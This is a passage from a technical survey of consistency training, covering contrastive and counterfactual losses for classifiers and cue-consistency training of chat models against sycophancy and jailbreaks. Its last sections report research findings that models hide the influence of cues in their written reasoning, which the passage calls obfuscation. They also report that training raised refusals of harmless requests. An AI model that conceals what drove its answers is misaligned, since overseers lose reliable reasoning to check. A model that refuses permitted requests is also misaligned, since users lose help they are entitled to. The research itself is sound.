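Dua and colleagues tested mainly on ROPES, a set of 14,322 questions that, according to *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (2019), tests whether a system can apply knowledge from a text in a new setting. ROPES already contains many near-identical questions with different answers, so they formed bundles by grouping training questions that share at least 80% of their words, without adding any text. Any difference from ordinary training therefore can't be due to extra or edited data, but it could be due to the loss, the grouping of related questions in training, or both.

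| Training on ROPES | Development accuracy | Development pair consistency | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 65.7 | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| With unlikelihood | 68.3 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| With answer-conditional loss | 74.5 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| With question-conditional loss | 76.6 | 64.7 | 60.5 |

The question-conditional loss gained 10.9 points on the development set but only 3.8 on the test set. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) reports that noun phrases make up 85% of the answers in the development set and 47% in the test set. Because of this shift, Dua and colleagues also ran a test on questions closer to the training data, setting aside part of the training set for development and using the original development set as the test set. The loss raised accuracy there from 66.1% to 75.5%. It therefore helps much more on questions like those in training than on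 questions of a different type.

On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on more than one passage, they could also compare the loss with pooled training. They generated opposites of the questions that compare two things, for example by exchanging "more" and "less". Pair consistency was 51.2% with ordinary training, 76.7% with pooled training on the generated questions and 87.3% with the question-conditional loss. Adding the generated questions accounted for about 70% of the total gain in consistency. On the test questions, F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 77.9, 80.7 and 84.3 respectively.

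The examples in a bundle have to be close to one another. Quoref, another reading dataset, had no natural bundles, so Dua and colleagues sampled wrong answers from the model instead. The score rose only from 84.8 to 85.0. Most of the sampled answers were ungrammatical variants of the right one, so they provided no useful contrast.

Johnson and Marasović (2023) re-examined the ROPES results in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* A more accurate model gets more complete pairs right even if its correct answers fall at random, so they calculated how often an equally accurate model with randomly placed correct answers would do no better on pairs. The figure was 100% for ordinary training, unlikelihood and the contrastive loss. They take this as a good sign, because the contrastive loss raised accuracy without losing consistency. However, the measure was already at its ceiling under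 ordinary training, so it could not show an improvement. Random placement gives a pair consistency of roughly the square of the accuracy, which is 43% for ordinary training and 59% for the question-conditional loss. The actual figures are 9 and 6 points higher, respectively. The question-conditional loss made the model answer more questions correctly, but pair consistency rose no more than the higher accuracy would predict.

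Johnson and Marasović also tried a contrastive loss of this kind on CondaQA, a dataset about negation in which one edit removes the negation from the text and another changes what the negation applies to. They used two sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. On pairs in which the edit removes the negation, the best setting they tried raised pair consistency from 42.4% to 44.9% for the smaller model and from 60.7% to 63.8% for the larger one. On pairs in which the edit changes what the negation applies to, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Some settings gave no gain, and all the gains are far below the 12.6 points that Dua and colleagues found on the ROPES development set.

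## Consistency penalties for edits that keep the label

When an edit keeps the label, the model's output should stay the same. A consistency penalty measures how much the output changes and is added to the ordinary loss. If the spurious feature is a known list of words, a program can make these edits by swapping words. For other features, researchers now use language models to make them. For natural language inference, *UNMASK* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to remove a phrase that correlates with one label, keep the relation between the two sentences, and avoid replacing the phrase with a near-synonym.

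### Counterfactual logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced the method for images, penalising the difference between a classifier's logits for a photograph and for a copy altered to fool it. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a classifier that detects toxic comments. The baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, because words like "gay" are relatively frequent in toxic training comments. In most comments, swapping the identity term should not change the label.

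Their loss, counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), is

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the label of comment $x$, $g(x)$ is the logit for "toxic", and $f(x)$ is the corresponding probability. $\Phi(x)$ is the set of edits made by swapping identity terms, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Computing the whole average would require running the model on dozens of edits per comment, so the program samples one edit at random for each comment.

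For the two sentences above, the logits are 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty is 7.8 before weighting. Cross-entropy applies only to the original, so the edit needs no label. Pooled training instead gives the edit the original's label.

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12. The table gives the average difference in predicted probability between a non-toxic text and its edits, averaged over ten runs. The first and third columns are for short comments from another forum, and the second is for sentences built from templates.

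| Training | Training terms | Training terms, templates | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Pooled training | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

With λ = 1, CLP removed 95% of the gap on the training terms, while pooled training removed 9% and widened the gap on the template sentences. But the penalty minimises almost the same quantity that the table reports, so a gap near zero on the training terms is expected. On held-out terms, CLP with λ = 1 did barely better than pooled training.

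CLP did not make the classifier more accurate either. All the methods ranked toxic above non-toxic comments about equally well. Among comments that mention an identity term, the models with smaller gaps wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. With λ = 5, CLP misclassified 83 comments that the baseline got right and correctly classified 20 that the baseline got wrong. In 27 of the 83, the identity term affected the correct label.

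Pooled training probably does so little here because random swaps weaken a spurious correlation without removing it. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with coloured digits. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images, and the test set reverses the relation. Randomly recoloured copies agree 50% of the time, so colour still agrees with the label in 70% of the pool. Pooled training did no better than chance on the test set, while a consistency penalty reached about 72%, close to the 75% ceiling set by label noise. Human edits that flip the label avoid this problem because they balance the data exactly.

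Part of a logit penalty's effect may not come from the pairing. A model can halve the penalty by halving all its logits, without changing which comments it ranks as more toxic. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) notes that, in the original image experiments, pairing unrelated images also worked reasonably well and shrinking the logits worked better. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) cast doubt on the image results themselves. Smaller logits don't fully explain the effect in the toxicity model, though. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of two identity terms rose from 0.25 in the baseline to 0.87 with λ = 5, so the model had come to represent the terms almost interchangeably.

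### Restricting the pairs for hate speech

Some swaps change the label. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and a penalty on that pair trains the model to miss the insult. Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such cases, but the gap on toxic comments also fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. All comments share the same word vectors, so once the vectors for identity terms converge, the model can no longer distinguish those terms in any comment.

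Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, select individual edits instead. In a hateful post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" keeps the label, but replacing it with "women" does not. To separate the two cases automatically, they compute the probability $P$ that the language model GPT-2 gives to each sentence, and pair a post $x$ only with the edits

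$$x_{cf} = \{x' \in \text{substitute}(x, S) : P(x') \ge P(x)\}$$

where $S$ is a list of 77 group terms and $\text{substitute}(x, S)$ is the set of all swaps. The reasoning is that a stereotype about one group becomes less probable when a sentence attaches it to another. The loss is otherwise the same as CLP, except that it sums over all the selected edits.

They trained BERT on posts from two sites, Gab and Stormfront. F1 combines the share of hateful posts the model finds with the share of its hate labels that are correct. The gap is the difference in logits on neutral template sentences.

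| Training | F1, Gab | Gap, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Gap, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.30 | 1.99 | 78.52 | 1.16 |
| Pairs from non-hateful posts only | 70.02 | 1.98 | 77.62 | 0.98 |
| Random words in place of group terms | 66.45 | 1.24 | 80.62 | 0.99 |
| Edits that GPT-2 finds as likely | 73.31 | 0.87 | 81.99 | 0.53 |

Selecting edits by likelihood gave the best F1 and the smallest gap on both sites. On Gab, the random-word control produced two thirds of the reduction in the gap, though with a large drop in F1, so much of the reduction there does not depend on choosing sensible swaps.

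The filter is also imprecise. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter did not limit the effect to suitable pairs either. On stereotyped sentences, where the group term matters, the gap on Gab fell from 2.22 to 0.75, about as far as with pairs from all non-hateful posts (0.76). *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) replaces the language model with a function that approximates human judgements of which pairs deserve equal treatment.

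### When a constraint beats pooled training

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare the two ways of using the same edits in linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. There are $N$ training inputs, each a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. The label is $y_i = x_i \cdot \theta^* + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector and $\epsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each input has $\alpha$ edits, which have the same label as the input, including its noise.

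Pooled training fits all $(1+\alpha)N$ inputs by least squares. Consistency training fits only the originals, under the constraint that every edit gets exactly the same prediction as its original. This corresponds to an infinitely large penalty weight. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the fitted predictions and the noise-free ones, over the originals and their edits. Its expected value is

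$$\text{constraint: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{pooling: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

The number $d_{\text{aug}}$ counts the independent directions in which the edits move the inputs. If the edits change only two features, and vary them independently, $d_{\text{aug}}$ is 2.

Least squares fits some of the label noise with each weight it is free to choose, and each free weight adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the excess risk. The constraint forces the weight vector to have no component along the edited directions, which leaves $d - d_{\text{aug}}$ free weights. Pooled training keeps all $d$ free. The copies do not average out the noise, because each repeats the noise of its original. The number $d'$, between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$, measures how much noise pooled training still fits through the edited directions:

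$$d' = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(M^\top (P_A - P_S)\, M\big)}{1+\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the matrix that copies the $N$ labels onto all $(1+\alpha)N$ inputs. The matrix $P_A$ projects onto the predictions that pooled training can produce, and $P_S$ projects onto those the constraint allows. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

In their example, $d = 30$, $N = 50$, $\sigma = 1$, and only the first five features affect the label. If the edits change the other 25, then $d_{\text{aug}} = 25$. The excess risk is $5/50 = 0.10$ with the constraint and $(5 + d')/50$ with pooling. Since $d'$ is at most 25, the excess risk with pooling can reach 0.60.

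Where pooling falls in that range depends on the edits, which in this example reverse the sign of some features and double others. A reversed feature has the values $v$ and $-v$ under the same label, so least squares gives it zero weight and it adds nothing to $d'$. A doubled feature has the values $v$ and $2v$, which still rise and fall together, and it adds about 0.9. If the edits reverse all 25 features, pooling also has an excess risk of 0.10. If they double all 25, $d'$ is about 22 and the excess risk is about 0.54. For a linear model, swapping "horror" and "romance" in every review is like reversing a sign, so pooled training would remove the genre weight as effectively as the constraint does.

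The theorem assumes that the edits leave the label's distribution unchanged, that the true relation is linear in the features the model uses, and that the data determine a unique solution. It covers error only on the training inputs and their edits, not out-of-distribution accuracy. The constraint's advantage, $d'\sigma^2/N$, also shrinks with more data. With 5,000 inputs instead of 50, it would be at most 0.005.

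The theorem does not cover text, where a network computes the features and an edit changes all of them at once. It also does not apply to edits that flip the label, because the constraint would require the same prediction for two texts with different labels. Yang, Dong and colleagues have a separate theorem for edits that slightly change the label.

They tested the prediction on 10,000 labelled photographs from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. With one altered copy per photograph, accuracy was 70.1% with a penalty and 67.9% with pooled training. With 15 copies, the figures were 70.3% and 69.3%, respectively. The penalty helped most when there were few copies, as the theory suggests, but its weight needed tuning. With seven copies, a weight of 5 gave 70.6%, while a weight of 20 gave 68.7%, below the 69.4% from pooled training.

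*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about pooling from a different theory, which concerns how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Pooling is not optimal even if some available classifier is right on every original and every altered copy. If the available classifiers can fit the originals but not all the copies, pooling can do worse than training without copies, and every method that does not distinguish originals from copies is suboptimal. This is an argument against pooling more than for a penalty, since forcing equal outputs could also hurt when no accurate classifier gives originals and their copies the same output.

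### Directions to ignore and directions to use

A linear classifier gives a text $x$ and its edit $x'$ the same score if its weight vector is perpendicular to $x' - x$. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is then parallel to $x' - x$, so the edit cannot move a text across it.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, penalise the variance of the predictions within a group of examples that have the same label and show the same object, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. For two examples, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions. They illustrate the penalty with points in a plane, where only 500 of the 20,000 training points were grouped. Pooled training drew a roughly horizontal boundary and, when the test data shifted, misclassified every test point of one class,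 for an error of 51%. With the penalty, the boundary lined up with the direction in which the grouped points varied, and the error fell to about zero.

For a label-flipping pair, by contrast, the score should change along the edit, and the boundary should pass between the two texts. The example used for gradient supervision represents a review by its wording and its genre. Changing a favourable review of a romance to an unfavourable one moves it from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so the weight on wording should be large. Changing the genre instead moves it to (1, −1) and keeps the label, so the weight on genre should be zero.

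The two kinds of pair also affect unedited features differently. Gradient supervision penalises any weight on an unedited feature, but the consistency penalty on the genre swap is zero for weights of (1, 0), (5, 0) or (0, 0), so the model can still learn from cross-entropy any other feature that predicts the label. Incomplete edits are therefore less harmful when they keep the label, because a missing edit leaves a spurious feature in use but does not remove a causal one. However, a label-preserving pair gives no information about which features to use, and each spurious feature needs its own edits.

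### What to compare, and which side to hold fixed

A penalty can compare the original and edited texts at several points in the model. Primes mark values for the edited text, and $y'$ is its correct label.

| Compared quantity | Penalty on a pair | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Logits $z$ | $\lVert z - z' \rVert^2$ | Every class has the same raw score |
| Probabilities $p$ | $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / p'_k)$, the KL divergence | Every class has the same probability |
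| Representations $h$ | $\lVert h - h' \rVert^2$ | The two vectors are equal |
| Losses $\ell$ | $(\sqrt{\ell} - \sqrt{\ell'})^2$ | $y$ and $y'$ get the same probability |

A penalty on logits can be large even when the predictions match: logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) give identical probabilities, but the squared distance between them is 18. When the model is confident, a penalty on probabilities can be close to zero even though the logits differ greatly. In a model with one logit, values of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997.

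Equal representations guarantee equal logits, but a penalty on the distance between representations does not depend on the direction of the change. *Learning Multimodal Data Augmentation in Feature Space* (2022) describes two altered copies at the same distance from an original, one of which lies across the decision boundary. The distance penalty is the same for both, but a penalty on outputs is much larger for the copy across the boundary.

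In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared six penalties on images and recommended the squared distance between logits. Penalties on probabilities or on the layer before the logits did substantially worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the squared distance raised worst-case accuracy (the share of photographs classified correctly under every transformation tested) from 76.5% to 79.4% for changes in texture, from 49.0% to 51.1% for rotation and from 77.7% to 83.4% for contrast. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 4.3 points for texture and 3.0 for rotation, and rose by 1.7 for contrast. They chose each penalty's weight from eight candidates by worst-case accuracy. This gave the penalties an advantage over pooled training, which has no such weight.

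A penalty on losses still works when the correct output changes with the edit. Huang, Halbe and colleagues tested this on a system that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue, such as a train to Cambridge. Their edits scramble the place names, so the correct output changes too. The share of dialogue turns that were entirely right was 59.2% with pooled training, 51.2% with the KL penalty and 60.0% with the loss penalty. When the test dialogues had unfamiliar place names, the shares were 53.1%, 40.5% and 56.1%. The KL penalty hurts because it pushes the model to give the same output when the name has changed.

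Another choice is whether the gradient reaches both texts. In a symmetric penalty such as CLP, training moves both outputs towards each other, and the labels on the originals determine where they meet. With λ = 5, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both ended at a 14% probability of being toxic. If training held the output for "Some people are gay" fixed at 98%, the penalty would pull the harmless edit up to 98%. Holding one side fixed makes sense only when that side is more reliable. A common source of reliable targets is a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. For models that write whole answers, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward computed over matched pairs of prompts.

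### The constant solution

A model that gives every text the same output is useless but has a consistency penalty of zero. Contrastive losses prevent this with negative pairs, which a constant representation cannot separate. With a consistency penalty, the cross-entropy term prevents it. A model that gives each of $K$ classes the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\log K$, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. Any classifier that ignores the edits and has a lower cross-entropy loss also has a lower total loss.

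The same comparison shows how large a weight $\lambda$ is enough to keep the penalty small. The constant model's total loss is $\log K$ for any $\lambda$, so the best model's total is at most $\log K$ and its average penalty is at most $\log K / \lambda$. With ten classes and a weight of 100, this limit is 0.023. Huang, Halbe and colleagues derive this bound for their loss penalty, and the best weight was between 0.2 and 100 in all their experiments.

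In principle a larger weight does no harm, but training can get stuck near the constant solution before it finds a better one. On rotated digits, several penalties with large weights ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, and changing the learning rate did not help. The square roots in the loss penalty reduce this risk. Early in training, when the losses on a pair might be 4 and 3, the penalty is 0.07, whereas the plain difference is 1. Once the original's loss is near zero, the two measures are almost the same, so the model learns the labels first and the invariance later. Still, on a visual question-answering task, raising the weight brought consistency to 98% but lowered accuracy by six or seven points.

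A penalty also helps only if the edits expose a fault that pooled training doesn't fix. When Huang, Halbe and colleagues trained on digits rotated as widely as those in the test set, none of the penalties improved on pooled training. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), the edits randomly swapped, deleted or repeated words in short user requests, and the classifier was already trained with a contrastive loss. Adding a consistency loss more than tripled the training time. Accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9%, a difference within the noise, and consistency stayed at about 89%.

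## Consistency training of chat models on paired prompts

Chat models write whole answers instead of choosing from a list of labels, but irrelevant words in the prompt can change those answers too. Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4" and the model picks B. If the user first writes "I like answer A", the model may pick A instead. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong.

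The two prompts form a label-preserving pair, because the user's remark does not change the correct answer. The remark is the cue, the question alone is the clean prompt, and the question with the cue is the cued prompt. Such pairs are easy to generate, since a program can add a cue to any multiple-choice question. They also need no labels, because the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt is the target. That target stays fixed during training, so the model cannot minimise the loss by giving every prompt the same answer, as it could with a consistency penalty alone. However, the method assumes that the model already behaves well on clean prompts.

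### Matching the whole answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, called answer matching below. The model first writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt $x_0$. Training then raises the probability of that same answer after the cued prompt $x_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_c), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0)$$

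Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the words of the answer.

Suppose the model picks B 90% of the time on the clean prompt and 30% of the time on the cued one. Then 90% of the targets are B and 10% are A, so the average loss is $-0.9\log 0.3 - 0.1\log 0.7 = 1.12$. The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the model also picks B 90% of the time on the cued prompt. Training therefore moves the model towards its own behaviour on the clean prompt, even when that behaviour is wrong.

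Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, mainly when it wrote a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before its final answer. Cues affect this reasoning as well as the answer. When given a clean prompt with a question about oil spills, the model wrote that oil makes nutrients less available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt included a cue for option B, the model wrote that the oil would break down and make nutrients more available.

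They trained on 10,000 pairs, half with a chain of thought and half without. The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right and the model could not do well by always rejecting it. They mixed in 10,000 general instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses to preserve the model's other abilities. As a control, they used self-training, which fine-tuned the model in the same way on the same amount of text, but with its own answers to prompts without cues.

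They measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option with the cue than without it. They tested on question sets not used in training and averaged eight fine-tuning runs for each method. Only the cue in the first row appeared in training.

| Cue | Untrained | Self-training | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
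| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Answer matching cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the untrained cues by 37% on average. Self-training alone produced 7 of the 20 points gained on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 gained on the untrained cues, so the pairs contributed about two thirds of the improvement.

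The two weakest results have plausible explanations. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument in the prompt leads the model to copy flawed steps, while the other cues only anchor it to an option. When the cue is the order of the options, there is no text for the model to learn to ignore. Training used 64 GPT-4 paraphrases of the suggestion and a negated version. When training used only one wording instead, the average effect of the untrained cues fell by only 20%. More varied cues helped here, as more varied edits did for classifiers.

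Answer matching also reduced errors that a human grader might miss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the share of GPT-3.5's responses that followed the cue and gave coherent reasoning for the wrong answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after training.

### Matching the activations

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector that its layers update in turn. The vectors after each layer are called activations. If the cued prompt produced the same activations as the clean prompt, the cue could not affect the answer through them.

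Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first tested this without training. They padded a clean prompt to the length of its cued version and recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on it. When the model read the cued prompt, they replaced its activations at every layer and prompt position with the recorded ones, but left the activations for the answer unchanged. On MMLU questions where the user suggested a wrong option, the model avoided that option 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the swap. Swapping at a single middle layer gave 65%.

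The figure of 86% is close to the best possible. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the clean MMLU questions correctly. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks any given wrong option 13% of the time without a cue and avoids it 87% of the time. The swap therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

Activation consistency training, or activation matching, trains the model to produce those activations itself:

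$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_c) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_0)\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}$ is the average over tokens and layers. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the clean activations as constants, so gradients flow only through the cued activations.

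The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched every position. In the arithmetic example, the remark comes first, so the shared ending is the whole question. The tokens there are identical, but the remark before them changes their vectors. If the cue comes last, the shared ending can shrink to the markers that close the prompt, so the loss compares far fewer vectors. The loss does not use any answers.

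### Sycophancy results and two baselines

Irpan and colleagues compared the two objectives on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. They built pairs involving a user who prefers a wrong option, using the same three question sets as Chua and colleagues, and tested on MMLU. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best balanced avoiding sycophancy with answering clean questions correctly.

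They also tried two baselines. The first, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected answer to the same prompt. Here the prompt was the cued one, the preferred answer was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected answer was its answer to the cued prompt. This baseline uses the same pairs but also pushes the model away from its current response. The second replaced the model's fresh answers with stale ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues.

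The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not pick the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | Preference training | Answer matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
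| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

On the Gemma models, answer matching gained 10 to 13 points and activation matching gained 11 to 15. On Gemini, activation matching gained only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy on clean questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Otherwise the two objectives did little harm to accuracy, and they raised it slightly on the 27-billion-parameter models.

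These scores include ordinary mistakes, in which a model picks the suggested option without being swayed by it. By the same estimate as for Gemma 2 2B, answer matching removed 30% to 45% of the cue's effect, depending on the model. That is far less than the 86% that Chua and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, although the models and tests differ.

Preference training was best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering its score from 86.0% to 73.0%. One possible reason is that Gemini already rarely followed the cue. Its preferred and rejected answers would then usually contain the same choice, and the training would mostly contrast incidental differences in wording.

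Stale answers hurt Gemini most, lowering its accuracy on clean questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Irpan and colleagues point out that old answers may come from an older, weaker model or follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. Answers that the current model writes just before training avoid both problems. How old the answers are also seems to matter. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to fulfil a harmful request that it would normally refuse, stale answers from the previous generation of Google models did not consistently do worse than fresh ones.

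Answer matching protected against jailbreaks much better than activation matching. On one test set, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 67.8% of the time before training, 52.2% after activation matching, 3.5% after preference training and 2.9% after answer matching. All three methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The share they answered fell from 98.1% to 95.2% with activation matching, 73.1% with answer matching and 63.8% with preference training.

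The two objectives also change a model differently. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, answer matching moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and activation matching barely lowered the answer loss.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it mentions what influenced the answer. Answer matching discourages this because the target answer comes from the clean prompt and never mentions the cue, so training lowers the probability of any response that does. A model could reduce the loss by no longer mentioning the cue, even if the cue still affects its answer. GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned cues even before training. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 answers that followed a cue and found that, for most cues, the reasoning never mentioned it. When the cue was a suggested answer, the reasoning mentioned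 it in 4% of cases before training and in none afterwards.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, call the effect obfuscation and propose a loss that avoids the direct pressure. It matches only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $N$ answers, and a classifier $T$ returns 1 if an answer picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. The rate for the prompt is $p_x$, the average of $T$. The rate on the clean prompt is the reference, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Each answer to the cued prompt then receives the reward

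$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,\big(T(x, y_i) - p_x\big)$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it. A cued sample that picks the suggested option gets a reward of $-(0.40 - 0.05)(1 - 0.40) = -0.21$. Any other cued sample gets $-(0.35)(0 - 0.40) = +0.14$. The average is zero, since $0.4 \times (-0.21) + 0.6 \times 0.14 = 0$, so the reward only shifts probability from one group of answers to the other. If the cued rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse and training would push it back up.

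The formula follows from minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})^2$ with the reference held fixed. The gradient of this loss is $(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})$ times the gradient of $p_x$, which reinforcement learning estimates by weighting each sampled answer by $T - p_x$. Estimating the rate from samples introduces an error proportional to $1/N$. Imran and colleagues used $N = 128$.

GRPO, the algorithm they use, normally also divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same question. This cancels the common factor of 0.35, so the gap between the rates determines the direction of an update but not its size.

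The reward depends only on the chosen option, so the reasoning can mention the cue without penalty. It also doesn't capture some effects of the cue. If a cue for A moves the model from the correct B to a wrong C, neither the rate of A nor the reward changes.

Unlike the other two objectives, rate matching does not require a clean prompt. The reference can be the average rate over several versions of a prompt, which helps when the cue is impossible to remove, for example because the user's views show only in the style of the text. However, Imran and colleagues used a clean reference in all their experiments.

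### Rate matching against answer matching

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI, using only one cue, an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with that cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, earlier examples with wrong answers, a black square beside one option, and a wrong answer inserted into the model's own previous turn.

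They first counted the questions on which adding the cue switched the model's answer to the cued option. Both methods significantly reduced this number on the trained cue, and answer matching reduced it more. On the five untrained cues, the two methods reduced it by equivalent amounts on Llama. On GPT OSS, only rate matching reduced the average across those cues. Answer matching left the average about the same, mainly because it made the model significantly more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its previous turn.

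They then measured the share of switched answers in which the model mentioned the cue. Answer matching substantially lowered this share for both models, on the trained cue and on average across the untrained cues. Rate matching did not significantly lower the share on any untrained cue, and it raised the untrained average for GPT OSS. However, it lowered the share on the trained cue for GPT OSS, so rate matching reduces the problem without removing it.

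As a control, Imran and colleagues ran each method on two clean copies of every question. With answer matching, the share of mentions stayed close to the untrained model's. This rules out fine-tuning alone as the cause of the drop and points to the pairing of a cued prompt with a clean answer. In the controls, switching rates also stayed close to the untrained model's on most cues not used in training.

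Part of the drop could come from how they selected the questions. Some answers switch by chance, because the model samples its words at random, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that did not affect it. When training removes real influence, chance switches make up more of the remaining switches, so the share of mentions falls even if the model still mentions every cue that affects it. This cannot explain the results on GPT OSS, though, where answer matching left the average switching rate on untrained cues unchanged and mentions still fell.

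Neither method made the models noticeably less accurate on clean questions. Llama's accuracy was 13% before training, 16% after answer matching and 18% after rate matching, while GPT OSS scored 11%, 14% and 10%. All of these differences are within the margin of error. The exam is hard, as the low scores show, and may be too hard for a fair comparison with earlier results, since Imran and colleagues attribute their smaller reductions from answer matching, relative to those of Chua and colleagues, to training on much easier questions than those in the test.

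Answer matching needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect, while rate matching needed only 64. But rate matching sampled 128 answers to each of a question's two prompts, or 16,384 answers in total, while answer matching used one target answer per question.

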